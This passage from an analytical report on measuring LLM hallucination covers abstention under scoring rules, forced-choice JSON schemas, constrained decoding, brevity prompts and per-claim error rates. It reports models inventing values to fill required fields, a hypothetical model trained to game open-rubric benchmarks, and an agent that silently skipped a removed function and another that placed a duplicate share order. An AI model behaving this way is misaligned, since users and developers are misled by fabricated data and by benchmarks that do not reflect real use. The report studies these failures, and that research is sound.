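Mentioning a reward for abstaining cut the share of attempted questions by 16 percentage points. Making the reward four times as large cut it by only 4 more, though the threshold rose from 60% to 90%. GPT-4o mini, an older model, was even less sensitive, with attempts falling from 62% to 61% over the same range. When a wrong answer lost 100 points, GPT-5 mini still answered about 69% of the questions and got more than four in ten of those wrong. When "I don't know" earned 40 times as much as a right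 answer, so that no answer was worth giving, it still answered about 43%.

The effect of a larger reward was no bigger than the effect of changes that shouldn't matter. Multiplying all the points by ten doesn't change the threshold, but it lowered the attempt rate from 69% to 64%. The experiment also checks whether penalties and rewards are equivalent. An error penalty of 1 with a reward of 0.2 for abstaining gives the same threshold as no penalty with a reward of 0.6. GPT-5 mini attempted 69% of the questions under the first rule and 73.5% under the second. The penalty may have deterred some additional attempts, but the change in numbers could also explain a gap of that size.

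Other parts of the prompt had a stronger influence than the size of the reward:

- Adding five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence, lowered the attempt rate from 69% to 56% with the points unchanged. The share of attempts that were wrong fell from 42% to 36%.
- Removing the request for a confidence rating from the version with the principles lowered the attempt rate from 56% to 25%.
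- A prompt with no points at all, which just told the model to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know, cut attempts from 97% to 29%.

That last prompt gave the lowest error rate, 22% of attempts, but had a considerable drawback. Every prompt that allowed abstention also asked for a best guess after each "I don't know". Based on the published figures, about 36% of those guesses were right under the plain "I don't know" prompt. The same prompt made Llama 3 8B, a small open model, abstain on 99.8% of the questions.

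Zong and colleagues conclude that their full combination of points, principles and confidence ratings improves abstention, and it did in most of their comparisons with simpler prompts. But with +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, GPT-5 mini averaged 0.24 points per question without the principles and 0.34 with them, both less than the 0.4 it would have earned by always abstaining. This agrees with the negative scores in the *Nature* experiment, which used a different quiz and prompt.

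The test was hard for the model in some respects. Zong and colleagues set its reasoning effort to minimal, which left it little room to calculate a threshold. Their prompt also contained a competing instruction to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know. A model that is 70% sure of an answer doesn't meet that condition, even if the points favor abstaining. And since the model had to give a best guess anyway, it may not have treated abstaining as withholding an answer. (There is also some doubt about which model this was, because the appendix gives its identifier as "gpt-5.5".) A model with more time to reason and an explicit threshold might do better, as the four models in the *Nature* experiment perhaps did.

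Still, other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Zong and colleagues cite *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, a 2026 paper by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, as evidence that models often fail to change how often they abstain even when the penalty for a false answer varies widely. Most plausibly, current models follow instructions about whether to guess much better than they weigh the penalties for guessing wrong. A tester who wants a model to use a 90% threshold should probably state the threshold in words as well as the penalty, and check whether the answers meet it.

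### Questions from users who state no rule

People rarely attach a scoring rule to the questions they ask chatbots. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the rule out therefore has the advantage of making the test more like ordinary use. Stating the rule tests how well a model can adjust its guessing when told to, while leaving it out tests what the model does by default. For someone who asks GPT-5-mini a bare question, the relevant error rate is the 20.8% it had without a rule, not the 76.7% it had after being told to guess.

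Good performance with stated rules might not carry over to bare questions. A developer could train a model to abstain whenever the prompt mentions a penalty and to guess otherwise. The model would do well on every open-rubric benchmark but give its users as many false answers as before. Kalai and colleagues compare open rubrics to exams, where students guess more than they do in everyday life because they know how the exam is scored. That comparison assumes that models are already cautious when no rule is stated, which is true of GPT-5-mini but not of o4-mini.

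Format can affect how often a model abstains even when the prompt has no instructions about abstention. GPT-5 mini abstained on 63.2% of SimpleQA when given only the question. Zong and colleagues tested it on SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of the quiz. Their prompt neither allowed nor forbade abstention, but it required the response to begin with "Answer:". The model answered every question, and 87% of its answers were wrong. The reasoning settings and the questions also differed, so the required opening may not be the main cause, but neither group had told the model to guess.

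A tester who asks questions without stating the scoring rule also has to choose a penalty for wrong answers on the user's behalf, and no single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit, and that overstating such a limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty above zero fits that ranking, but the size of the penalty can change which model scores higher. On SimpleQA questions asked without the scoring rule, GPT-5 scores 12 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5 if errors carry no penalty, and 2 points lower if each error subtracts as much as a correct answer adds.

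## Forms that require a value in every field

When a program reads a language model's answer, the answer usually has to be a filled-in form. For example, a company that sorts customer complaints may store each one in a database with columns for the product, the problem and the customer's mood, and its software can't use a paragraph explaining that the mood is unclear. Developers therefore ask the model for JSON, a text format made up of named fields and values, and supply a schema that lists the fields and the kind of value each one accepts.

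A required field must have a value. A closed list, which programmers call an enum, limits that value to a few options, such as "positive", "negative" and "mixed". A required field with a closed list is a forced-choice question unless the list includes an escape value, such as "insufficient evidence", which the form accepts in place of a substantive answer. In fields that allow it, the empty value "null" can also serve as an escape value.

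OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* tells developers to mark every field as required. They can imitate an optional field by letting it accept null, but they must remember to do so. In one of the guide's examples, a weather tool accepts only F or C as the unit of temperature until the developer adds null. The guide also warns that the model "will always try to adhere to the provided schema", which can cause hallucinations when the input is unrelated to the schema.

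### How software enforces the form

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the form. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extracting data from long documents, explains that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer this. Their software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which tokens may come next. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens and $p(t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$, the new probability of each allowed token is

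$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)}$$

and every other token gets zero. Suppose a model has a 95% probability of starting its reply with "There is no data", 3% of writing "mixed", and 1% each of "positive" and "negative". If the form accepts only the last three, "mixed" rises to 60% and the other two to 20% each. Nobody reading the finished form can tell that the model would almost certainly have declined to answer.

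OpenAI's older JSON mode produced valid JSON but did not guarantee particular fields. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (OpenAI, 2024) announced output that follows the developer's schema. OpenAI combined constrained decoding with training on complex schemas. The new version of GPT-4o scored 100% on OpenAI's test of following complex schemas, compared with under 40% for an older GPT-4.

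A valid form can still contain false values. On *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all models produced valid JSON, but the best score for correct values was 83.0% for text sources, 67.2% for images and 23.7% for audio.

### PhantomFill

Most tests of abstention let models answer in prose. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked thirteen models the same questions in prose and in forms. The inputs could not support an answer, so any substantive answer was unfounded, as with survey questions about laws that don't exist.

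The main test used 40 invented social media posts. Each came with counts of likes and replies, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people were reacting, in one of three formats:

- two to four sentences of prose;
- a form with escape values, which accepted "insufficient_evidence" in closed lists and null in other fields;
- a form without escape values, which required a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation.

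A program scored the forms by checking for concrete values in the unanswerable fields, and another language model graded the prose. Usman defines the Coerced Fabrication Rate as the share of responses with invented values when the form has no escape values. The Escape Utilization Rate is 100% minus the share with invented values when the form has them. A response that refuses to fill in the form stays in the total but doesn't count as a fabrication.

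The table gives the share of responses that Usman counted as fabricated. The models below Claude Haiku are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

| Model | Prose | Form with escape values | Form without escape values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
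| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3.5 2B (each) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 described reactions it had no evidence for in one of 40 prose answers and in all 40 forms without escape values. In one of those forms, it called opinion "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. "Mixed" alone might have been an attempt at a noncommittal answer, like "neither support nor oppose" in the British survey about nonexistent bills, but the model clearly invented the themes.

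Usman's claim that "the form itself causes hallucination" fits GPT-5.5 much better than the other twelve models. Across those twelve, the average fabrication rate was 81% in prose and 84% in the form without escape values. Haiku's 55-point drop offsets some increases in that average, but most of the open-weight models were already inventing reactions in nearly every prose answer, so their rates could not rise much.

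Haiku's rate was 0% because it refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials and instead explained in prose why it couldn't do so honestly. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials.

Adding escape values eliminated GPT-5.5's fabrications and cut Gemma 4 26B's from 100% to 60%. The other eight open-weight models improved by at most eight percentage points. (Usman's abstract says that all nine ignored the escape values, which isn't quite right for Gemma.) Haiku got much worse with escape values. It refused every form without them, but when they were available it filled in the form and invented something 58% of the time. Perhaps the missing evidence is more obvious when there is no honest way to complete the form, but the experiment didn't test this.

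Each cell has 40 trials, except Opus's two form cells, which have 53. With 40 fabrications in 40 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from 91% to 100%, so the change in GPT-5.5 is very unlikely to be chance. Haiku's 55% and 58% are statistically indistinguishable. The posts come from templates, so they vary less than real posts would.

The prose scores are less certain than the form scores because they depend on a grader's judgment. A second grader agreed with the first on 93% of answers, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when graders always agree, was only 0.61. A stricter or more lenient grader could change the mid-range prose rates, such as Haiku's.

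Usman reached GPT-5.5 and the Claude models through their makers' command-line coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. Usman argues that such instructions would have made the measured effect smaller. They could also have made it larger, since developers of coding tools have good reason to instruct models to follow output formats exactly. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran through different tools, which could account for some of the difference between the two companies' models. Both companies have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which the experiment doesn't cover.

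### Closed lists and free text

Usman ran a second test with 20 customer support tickets. Each ticket included details such as call length, priority and the number of earlier contacts, but in place of the conversation it had a note that the call audio was "not transcribed". The form had fields for the customer's sentiment, main complaints and a representative quotation.

GPT-5.5 again fabricated nothing in prose or with escape values, and fabricated in all 20 forms without them. The results for each field show where:

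| Field | Kind of value | Invented by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | closed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | list of entries | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quotation | free text | 0 of 20 |

On a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts, the model entered "frustrated" as the sentiment. In the quotation field, it wrote that no quotation was available. According to the abstract, GPT-5.5 quoted customers it never heard, but it never did so in these trials. The fabrication rate is 100% if a form counts as fabricated when any of its fields is. Calculated by field, the rate is 38% (23 of 60).

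Usman concludes that models invent values where a disclaimer doesn't fit, and counts lists with a minimum number of entries among the risky fields. The complaints field only partly supports this, because GPT-5.5 invented nothing there in 17 of 20 forms. A required entry can still hold a disclaimer if it is free text. The closed list was the main problem for this model.

"Frustrated" is a reasonable guess about a customer who has already had to get in touch three times. But the database stores the guess the same way it stores a sentiment taken from a transcript, so any count of frustrated customers will include it. In prose, the model could have said that the customer was probably frustrated and explained why.

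All three Claude models scored 0% on the tickets in every format, including Sonnet, which had invented public reactions in 90% of the social media forms. Without escape values, Sonnet and Haiku refused all 20 tickets. Usman suggests that safety training may lead models to treat inventing one person's words as harmful but describing a crowd as a harmless summary, and adds that asking for a verbatim quotation makes the fabrication more obvious. The quotation can't be the whole explanation, since the social media form asked for one too. It may matter more that the ticket stated outright that there was no transcript, while the post just came without its replies. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it used only two subjects, which differ in several ways. But it shows that a model's result on one kind of form doesn't reliably predict its result on another.

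When Usman supplied the transcripts, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every required field correctly on all 20 tickets. They had therefore refused because the transcript was missing, not because of the form itself. This control used required fields, so it doesn't show whether escape values would also cause unnecessary abstentions, as the "Unknown" option did in the true/false tests by Ling and colleagues.

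### Escape values that models don't use

In the tests so far, Usman asked for JSON but did not enforce it, so a model could still refuse by writing prose. Usman then tested five open-weight models with constrained decoding, which made a prose refusal impossible. The models fabricated in 98 to 100% of trials without escape values and in every trial with them.

The social media form had four fields in these runs. Across 200 trials with escape values, 40 for each model, the models never used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. They used one 12 times for the level of controversy. In those 12 trials, the model typically entered "positive" for the sentiment, listed three themes, quoted a reaction nobody had written, and then entered "insufficient_evidence" for controversy.

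Usman argues that the models know about the escape value and avoid it wherever using it would mean giving up an answer. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 12 uses, nine by Qwen 2.5 7B and three by Llama 3.1 8B. The other three models never used an escape value. All five had also invented reactions in 82 to 100% of their prose answers, where they were free to decline. A simpler explanation is that they mostly failed to recognize that the evidence was missing. Similarly, many Germans who gave an opinion on the nonexistent Environmental Court had a "don't know" button but probably didn't think it applied to them.

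Constrained decoding can also lead a model to answer when it would otherwise have declined. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested this on routers, which are models that choose the software tool to handle a request. The prompt listed ten tools and told the model to answer "None" if none was suitable. In half of the 400 test items, the suitable tool was missing from the list. The constrained version allowed only the ten tool names and "None", so the model could always decline.

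The table shows results in English for three small Qwen3 models. The rates for free writing follow from the published differences.

| Model | Correctly declined, free | Correctly declined, constrained | Correct tool, free | Correct tool, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 65% | 36% | 26% | 43% |
| 1.7B | 77% | 51% | 34% | 45% |
| 4B | 57% | 48% | 13% | 73% |

Under constrained decoding, all three models chose the right tool more often but declined less often when no tool was suitable. With Korean requests, correct abstentions fell by 24.5 points for the 1.7B model but did not clearly change for the other two.

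Constrained decoding also controls where an answer ends, so Lee added a version in which the model wrote freely but had to stop after one line. For the 4B model, the one-line limit accounted for about 54 of the 60 points gained in choosing tools. For the smallest model in Korean, the limit lowered correct abstentions by 20 points and restricting the words raised them by 19.5, so comparing only unrestricted writing with constrained decoding would have shown almost no effect. Most of the abstentions gained by restricting the words replaced output with no readable answer, which is an improvement in format more than in judgment.

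These models are very small by current standards, and in English the largest of them lost the fewest abstentions, so the result may not carry over to leading models. Still, it shows that a model can abstain less often under a grammar than in free writing, even when the grammar includes an escape value.

### Instructions not to guess

Usman added a prompt instruction not to infer sentiment and to state clearly when there was no data on reactions. This cut fabrication from 39% to 4% in prose, but in the form without escape values it made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or the two Gemma models. Phi-4's fabrication rate on the form fell from 100% to 0% because it put null in every field, and Opus mostly avoided fabricating with or without the instruction.

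The comparison between prose and forms is loose because the prose figures come from an earlier version of the task. Each model also had only 10 trials with the form. Ten fabrications out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, so the instruction could have had a moderate effect that the test missed. For GPT-5.5, though, the instruction clearly didn't work as well in the form as it had in prose.

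The models were also told to state that there was no data, but the field accepted only a few sentiments, and none of them could express this. They had to break either the instruction or the form's rules, and four of the six models followed the form.

### Training to follow formats

Usman argues that developers train models to follow formats strictly but to abstain only as a preference, so models follow the format when the two conflict. GPT-5.5's results fit this explanation well. The model could notice missing evidence, since it did so in prose and used escape values whenever they were available.

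The best independent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its safety report on GPT-5.2. OpenAI removed the charts from questions about charts and counted how often a model answered anyway. Some prompts had strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer", while others were more lenient.

| Model | Answered without the chart, strict format | Answered without the chart, lenient format |
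|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

The strict format made almost no difference to GPT-5.1 but added 35 points for GPT-5.2. OpenAI concluded that the newer model prioritized following instructions over abstaining. A change that large between successive models is hard to explain by the format alone and suggests a difference in how OpenAI trained them. But GPT-5.2 also answered 20 points more often than GPT-5.1 in the lenient format, so format compliance explains only part of the increase from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

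Usman also argues that resistance depends on training rather than size, because Haiku refused the social media form, the larger Sonnet filled it in, and the still larger Opus mostly refused. These three models come from different releases and probably differ in many aspects of their training, so the results show that a larger model isn't always better but don't rule out an effect of size.

The training explanation is weaker for the open-weight models, because a model that invents reactions in 95% of its prose answers does so even without a form to fill in. Their results look more like a failure to detect missing evidence, though a tendency to follow formats may add to it. Gemma 4 e4B is the clearest case where both may contribute, because it fabricated in 65% of prose answers and in 92% of forms with escape values.

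In a function call, a model fills in the details of an action for other software to carry out. Models seem able to learn to ask for a missing detail without learning to report a missing function. In one example from *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026), a user told Qwen3-8B to fill up a car without saying how much fuel to add, and the model asked for the amount in liters. When the researchers removed the refueling function, the same model skipped that step without mentioning it and started the engine. Another model, xLAM-2-8b, tried to buy shares with a function the researchers had removed, and placed a duplicate order once they restored it. Asking for a missing detail is common in conversation, so models have probably had much more training in it than in reporting that a function doesn't exist.

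Forms can also make models less accurate on questions that do have answers, but the effect is smaller. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing, and found that most of the open-weight models did worse when they had to produce structured output. According to Lee's summary, asking for the format lowered scores by about 4 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by about 2 more. Recent commercial models scored almost as well with the format as without it. A test of that kind would not detect GPT-5.5's change from 2% to 100%, because every question in it has an answer.

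### What a refusal costs

Haiku's refusals are honest, but a program that expects JSON can't read them. Usman calls this problem the "refusal tax". If a company ran a thousand tickets a day through such a form and 50 had no transcript, a model that behaved as Haiku did in the test would cause 50 errors, and one that behaved as GPT-5.5 did would add 50 invented moods to the database. The errors would cause more trouble that day, but somebody would notice them, while the invented moods may go unnoticed.

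Developers have to plan for unusable output anyway. In *ExtractBench*, 103 of 210 attempts to extract data from documents failed to produce a valid form, for reasons such as empty responses, stray commas and files that exceeded a page limit. Constrained decoding raised the number of failures to 133, largely because the companies' systems rejected some of the more complicated forms. A refusal in prose could easily go unnoticed among errors like these.

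Many programs resend a request after an error. That would be a mistake here, because no honest answer fits the form and the program would accept only fabricated ones. Opus filled in the social media form with invented values in 13% of trials. If attempts were independent, a program that tried up to five times would get an invented answer about half the time.

On the support tickets, Opus refused in a better way, by returning valid JSON with its own fields for a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. Software can recognize a response like this if the developer has planned for it, but constrained decoding would block it unless the schema allowed it. OpenAI's system already returns safety refusals in a separate field. For input that doesn't suit the form, OpenAI suggests in its guide that developers tell the model to return empty values or a fixed sentence.

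An escape value avoids the error and lets the software look for the missing detail another way. *From archive to resource* (2026) describes how the drug company Bayer uses GPT-5.4 to extract details from old toxicology reports, instructing it to return null for anything it can't determine. When a field comes back unresolved, the system searches the report again for just that detail. If the model still finds nothing, the system falls back on Bayer's existing database for 11 of the fields, including the strain of animal and the dosing period. An invented value would prevent this fallback, because the system uses any value the model extracts instead of the one in the database. For another 16 fields, the database has no entry to compare, and the system accepts whatever the model extracts.

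## Instructions to be brief and the length of answers

Many companies tell their chatbots to answer briefly because short answers are cheaper to generate and reach the user sooner. This instruction can raise or lower the hallucination rate. A short answer makes fewer claims that could be wrong, but it may also leave out a correction or an expression of doubt that an honest answer needs.

### Short answers to questions with false premises

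The best-known evidence that brevity does harm comes from *Phare*, a set of tests by the company Giskard. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) turned stories from satirical websites, such as The Onion and its French and Spanish counterparts, into 876 serious-sounding questions. One asks which country plans to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. In the sample bad answer, the model names Italy and describes a nonexistent confidential agreement between the two governments.

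Three models graded the answers by majority vote. If a question rested on an invented event, an answer passed if it denied the event, said that the model knew of no such event, or made clear that the question was satirical. If the question was reasonable and only the satirical answer was false, an answer passed as long as it didn't repeat the satirical answer as fact, even if it was wrong in some other way. The score therefore measures resistance to satire more than ordinary accuracy.

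The researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's question. Four neutral versions either left it blank or said something like "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user". Four short versions asked for an answer "in a concise manner", "in a few words", "briefly" or "in a short manner". None of them set a word limit or mentioned what to do with a question that had no true answer.

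Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse with the short versions, and the largest drop was 20%. In a separate test, Le Jeune and colleagues had users present false claims either tentatively or confidently. Ten models were significantly worse at rejecting the claims when the user sounded confident, by up to 15%. The table combines the two sets of results.

| | Worse with a confident user | No significant effect of confidence |
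|---|---|---|
| Worse when told to be brief | Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3-0324 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick |
| No significant effect of brevity | DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 Max | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |

The three Claude models kept their accuracy when users sounded confident but lost accuracy when asked to be brief, while Qwen 2.5 Max did the opposite. A general tendency to be misled therefore doesn't fully explain the brevity effect. The six models in the bottom row may still have lost a little accuracy, since each gave only about 440 answers under each kind of prompt and the margin of error on the change is roughly five to seven points. A model that already treated most of the satire as fact would also have had less accuracy to lose.

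Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's announcement of the results, suggests that a good rebuttal takes space, so a model told to be concise must either invent a short answer or seem unhelpful by rejecting the question. This is plausible for a complicated conspiracy theory, but "No country has such a plan" is only six words and would have passed. I suspect the instruction matters more because it hints at the kind of answer the user expects. If someone asks "which country" and wants a reply in a few words, the obvious reply is the name of a country. The request then works much like a forced choice, although the model can still decline.

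Other work also suggests that lack of space isn't the whole explanation. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes two prompts that limit the answer to one sentence. One of them also tells the model to hedge if it is uncertain, which it can do within that limit. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that models often leave false claims uncorrected when the claims are part of a routine request, such as a task that assumes Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity. In such cases, the model may be focusing on the task rather than on whether its premise is true.

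A better test would combine a brevity instruction with explicit permission to decline, as Artificial Analysis's prompt does. Nobody seems to have run Phare's satirical questions with both. If permission to decline restored most of the lost accuracy, developers could keep the short answers.

The warning that "short answers cause hallucinations" is also broader than the results support. Le Jeune and colleagues report the effect of brevity only for Phare's satirical questions, not for its 679 ordinary factual questions, which are drawn from news and Wikipedia. Asking for a short answer may do no harm on an ordinary factual question, such as "What is the capital of Australia?"

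The models are also old. The 2025 paper deliberately left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Giskard added some in a second edition, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Berenstein (2025) reports in *Phare LLM benchmark V2* that these models were better at debunking false claims that users stated outright, but no better than other models when a question contained a subtle false premise. Berenstein doesn't report a new comparison of brief and neutral prompts, so the size of the effect on current models is unknown.

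### Counting errors by claim

Under all three denominators from the start of this report, a response counts as one answer that is right, wrong or missing. That works for a date but not for a biography, in which 38 statements might be true and two false. A grader can mark the whole biography wrong or report that 5% of its statements are false.

The two measures come apart as answers get longer. If each claim has a probability $e$ of being wrong and errors are independent, the probability that an answer with $n$ claims has at least one error is

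$$1-(1-e)^n$$

If 3% of a model's claims are false and errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with 40 claims has a 70% chance. The difference is due only to length, because the error rate per claim is the same.

Real errors aren't independent, because a model tends to make many of them on subjects it knows little about. Suppose nine answers in ten have an error rate of 1% per claim and the tenth, on an obscure subject, has a rate of 21%. The average is still 3%, but only about 40% of answers with 40 claims contain an error, instead of the 70% expected if errors were independent. A tester therefore has to measure both the error rate per claim and the share of answers with an error, because neither can be calculated from the other.

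FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, made it practical to count errors claim by claim. A language model breaks the response down into its smallest separate claims, which Min and colleagues call "atomic facts", and looks up every claim in Wikipedia. The score is factual precision, the share of these facts that Wikipedia supports.

Precision alone rewards a model for saying very little. A biography that consists of the statement "She was a physicist" gets 100% if she was one. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues published LongFact, a collection of prompts that ask for long factual answers, together with a score that adds a recall term. If an answer has $N$ claims, of which $S$ are supported, and a reader wants $K$ supported claims, then

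$$P=\frac{S}{N},\qquad R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

The combined score is high only if both precision $P$ and recall $R_K$ are high. Recall stops rising once the answer has $K$ supported claims, so padding the answer beyond that point doesn't help. The next table applies the formula to three invented answers.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Score, K = 5 | Score, K = 40 | Score, K = 64 |
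|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 22% | 14% |
| Medium | 40 | 36 | 90% | 95% | 90% | 69% |
| Long | 80 | 64 | 80% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

Each answer scores best at one of the three values of $K$. The tester chooses $K$ on the user's behalf, as with the size of an error penalty, and a score based on 64 facts is a poor guide for somebody who wants five facts about a virus.

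The recall term prevents a model from scoring well by making only a few claims, but it also removes any reward for abstaining when the model lacks any knowledge of the subject. An answer with no supported claims scores zero, whether it consists of "I don't know" or forty false claims.

### Why longer answers have a higher error rate

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* that the error rate per claim rises as answers get longer, whereas the arithmetic above holds it constant. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, and changed only the requested length, from about 100 words to about 500.

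The share of supported facts in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The error rate in the biographies therefore rose from 5.5% at 100 words to 9.5% at 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography has five times as many claims as a 100-word one and nearly nine times as many false ones.

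The absolute error rates depend on the checking method. FActScore checks a biography against one Wikipedia page, so it can mark a true statement as unsupported. For example, the actor Lanny Flaherty's page doesn't say who directed *The Devil's Advocate*, although the film's own page does. SAFE, the checker published with LongFact, searches Google instead, but takes about 28 minutes per response. Zhao and colleagues built a method that tries Wikipedia first and searches Google only for facts it can't find there. It agreed with human judgments on 89% of 786 facts, compared with 84% for SAFE and 70% for FActScore. The remaining 11% disagreement is larger than the four-point drop they were measuring, so the absolute error rates are uncertain. But it wouldn't create the trend unless the checker was stricter on long answers than on short ones.

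Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the drop, using the biographies.

**Early errors seemed to have little effect on later facts.** An error only slightly raised the chance that the next fact would also be wrong (a correlation of about 0.1) and had no clear effect beyond that, even though a model bases each sentence on what it has already written. The researchers also changed a fact in the first sentence, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had the model continue from there. Precision in the remaining sentences was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence.

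One experiment tested whether the model loses accuracy as its text gets longer. The model wrote a section about a person's early life and then 200 words about their career. Precision in the career section was 92.5% when the first section was 100 words long and 92.3% when it was about 400 words long.

**The model might run out of facts it knows well.** One experiment compared 400 words on a single part of a person's life with 400 words split equally between two parts. Covering two parts raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points (from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life). The total length was the same, so the model seems to have been less precise on a single part because it had to find more to say about it.

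They favor the third explanation, which they call "facts exhaustion". The topic experiment supports it well, but one of their examples fits it less well. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o correctly dated the start of his term as chief justice in Andhra Pradesh to 2010. In the 200-word version, it put his promotion in 2009. It hadn't run out of facts there, since it had given the right year in the shorter answer.

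The test of the first explanation is also narrow. A wrong birthday affects little else in an actor's biography, but a wrong profession, or a wrong first step in a proof, could affect everything that follows. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) argues that errors do build on each other within a response, and faster in larger models. In its experiments, making a model's word choices less risky partway through a response cut the rate of unsupported claims in the rest by 13 to 33 percentage points. Length changed by no more than 0.5%, so shorter answers can't explain the improvement. But the researchers picked the best version of the intervention for each model after seeing the results, so these figures are upper limits.

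The two studies can both be right, since one changed a single fact and the other changed how the model chose its words. Neither gives developers much reason to expect a long answer to be as accurate per claim as a short one. However, Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which longer descriptions had no more hallucinations, and their own results come from one model that OpenAI has long since replaced.

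### When the two rates disagree

OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart for the GPT-5 system card, gives both kinds of rate for four models with web search. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
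| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 Main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |

o3 is slightly more accurate than GPT-4o when measured per claim but slightly worse when measured per response, partly because it makes about one more claim in each response. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they show how the ranking can change depending on which measure is used. Compared with GPT-4o, o3 gave users roughly eight additional correct claims for each additional wrong one. Someone who wants a broad overview might accept that, but someone who will copy the whole answer into a report probably shouldn't.

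The response rate is as low as 22% because it counts only major errors, and the other 78% of responses are not all free of errors. If errors were independent and every error counted, about 70% of o3's responses would contain at least one.

The gap between the rates was wider for a later model. Zvi Mowshowitz's review *GPT 5.5* quotes OpenAI's finding that individual claims from GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those from GPT-5.4. According to Karo Zieminski's newsletter, the share of responses with an error fell by only 3% because GPT-5.5 puts more facts into each answer. If the 23% refers to a fall in the error rate per claim, about a quarter more claims per answer would cancel most of the gain. OpenAI drew the test from conversations in which users had reported a hallucination. Mowshowitz points out that this should slightly favor a new model, since an existing model had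 already failed in those cases.

A developer deciding whether to ask for short answers has to weigh this effect against the one Phare found. Suppose a chatbot's long answers contain 20 claims with an error rate of 3% each, and its short ones contain three claims with an error rate of 2% each. On ordinary questions, 46% of the long answers and 6% of the short ones then contain an error. Suppose also that when a question has a false premise, the chatbot accepts it in 25% of long answers and 45% of short ones. Short answers then contain errors less often overall, unless more than about two-thirds of the questions have false premises, which would be unusual.

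But that calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A wrong date late in a long answer may never matter to the user, whereas an answer that accepts a false premise is misleading throughout. A company that sells medical advice might reasonably prefer longer answers even if few of its users ask questions with false premises. It might also reasonably use short answers by default and let the model write more when it needs to correct the user.

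### Giving less detail

A model that is uncertain can also give a less precise answer. If its best estimate for the date of an event is 1994, but the event could have been a few years earlier or later, it can answer "in the 1990s". This is a partial abstention, because the model gives the decade but not the year. Such an answer is no longer than a full one, so it fits within even a strict word limit.

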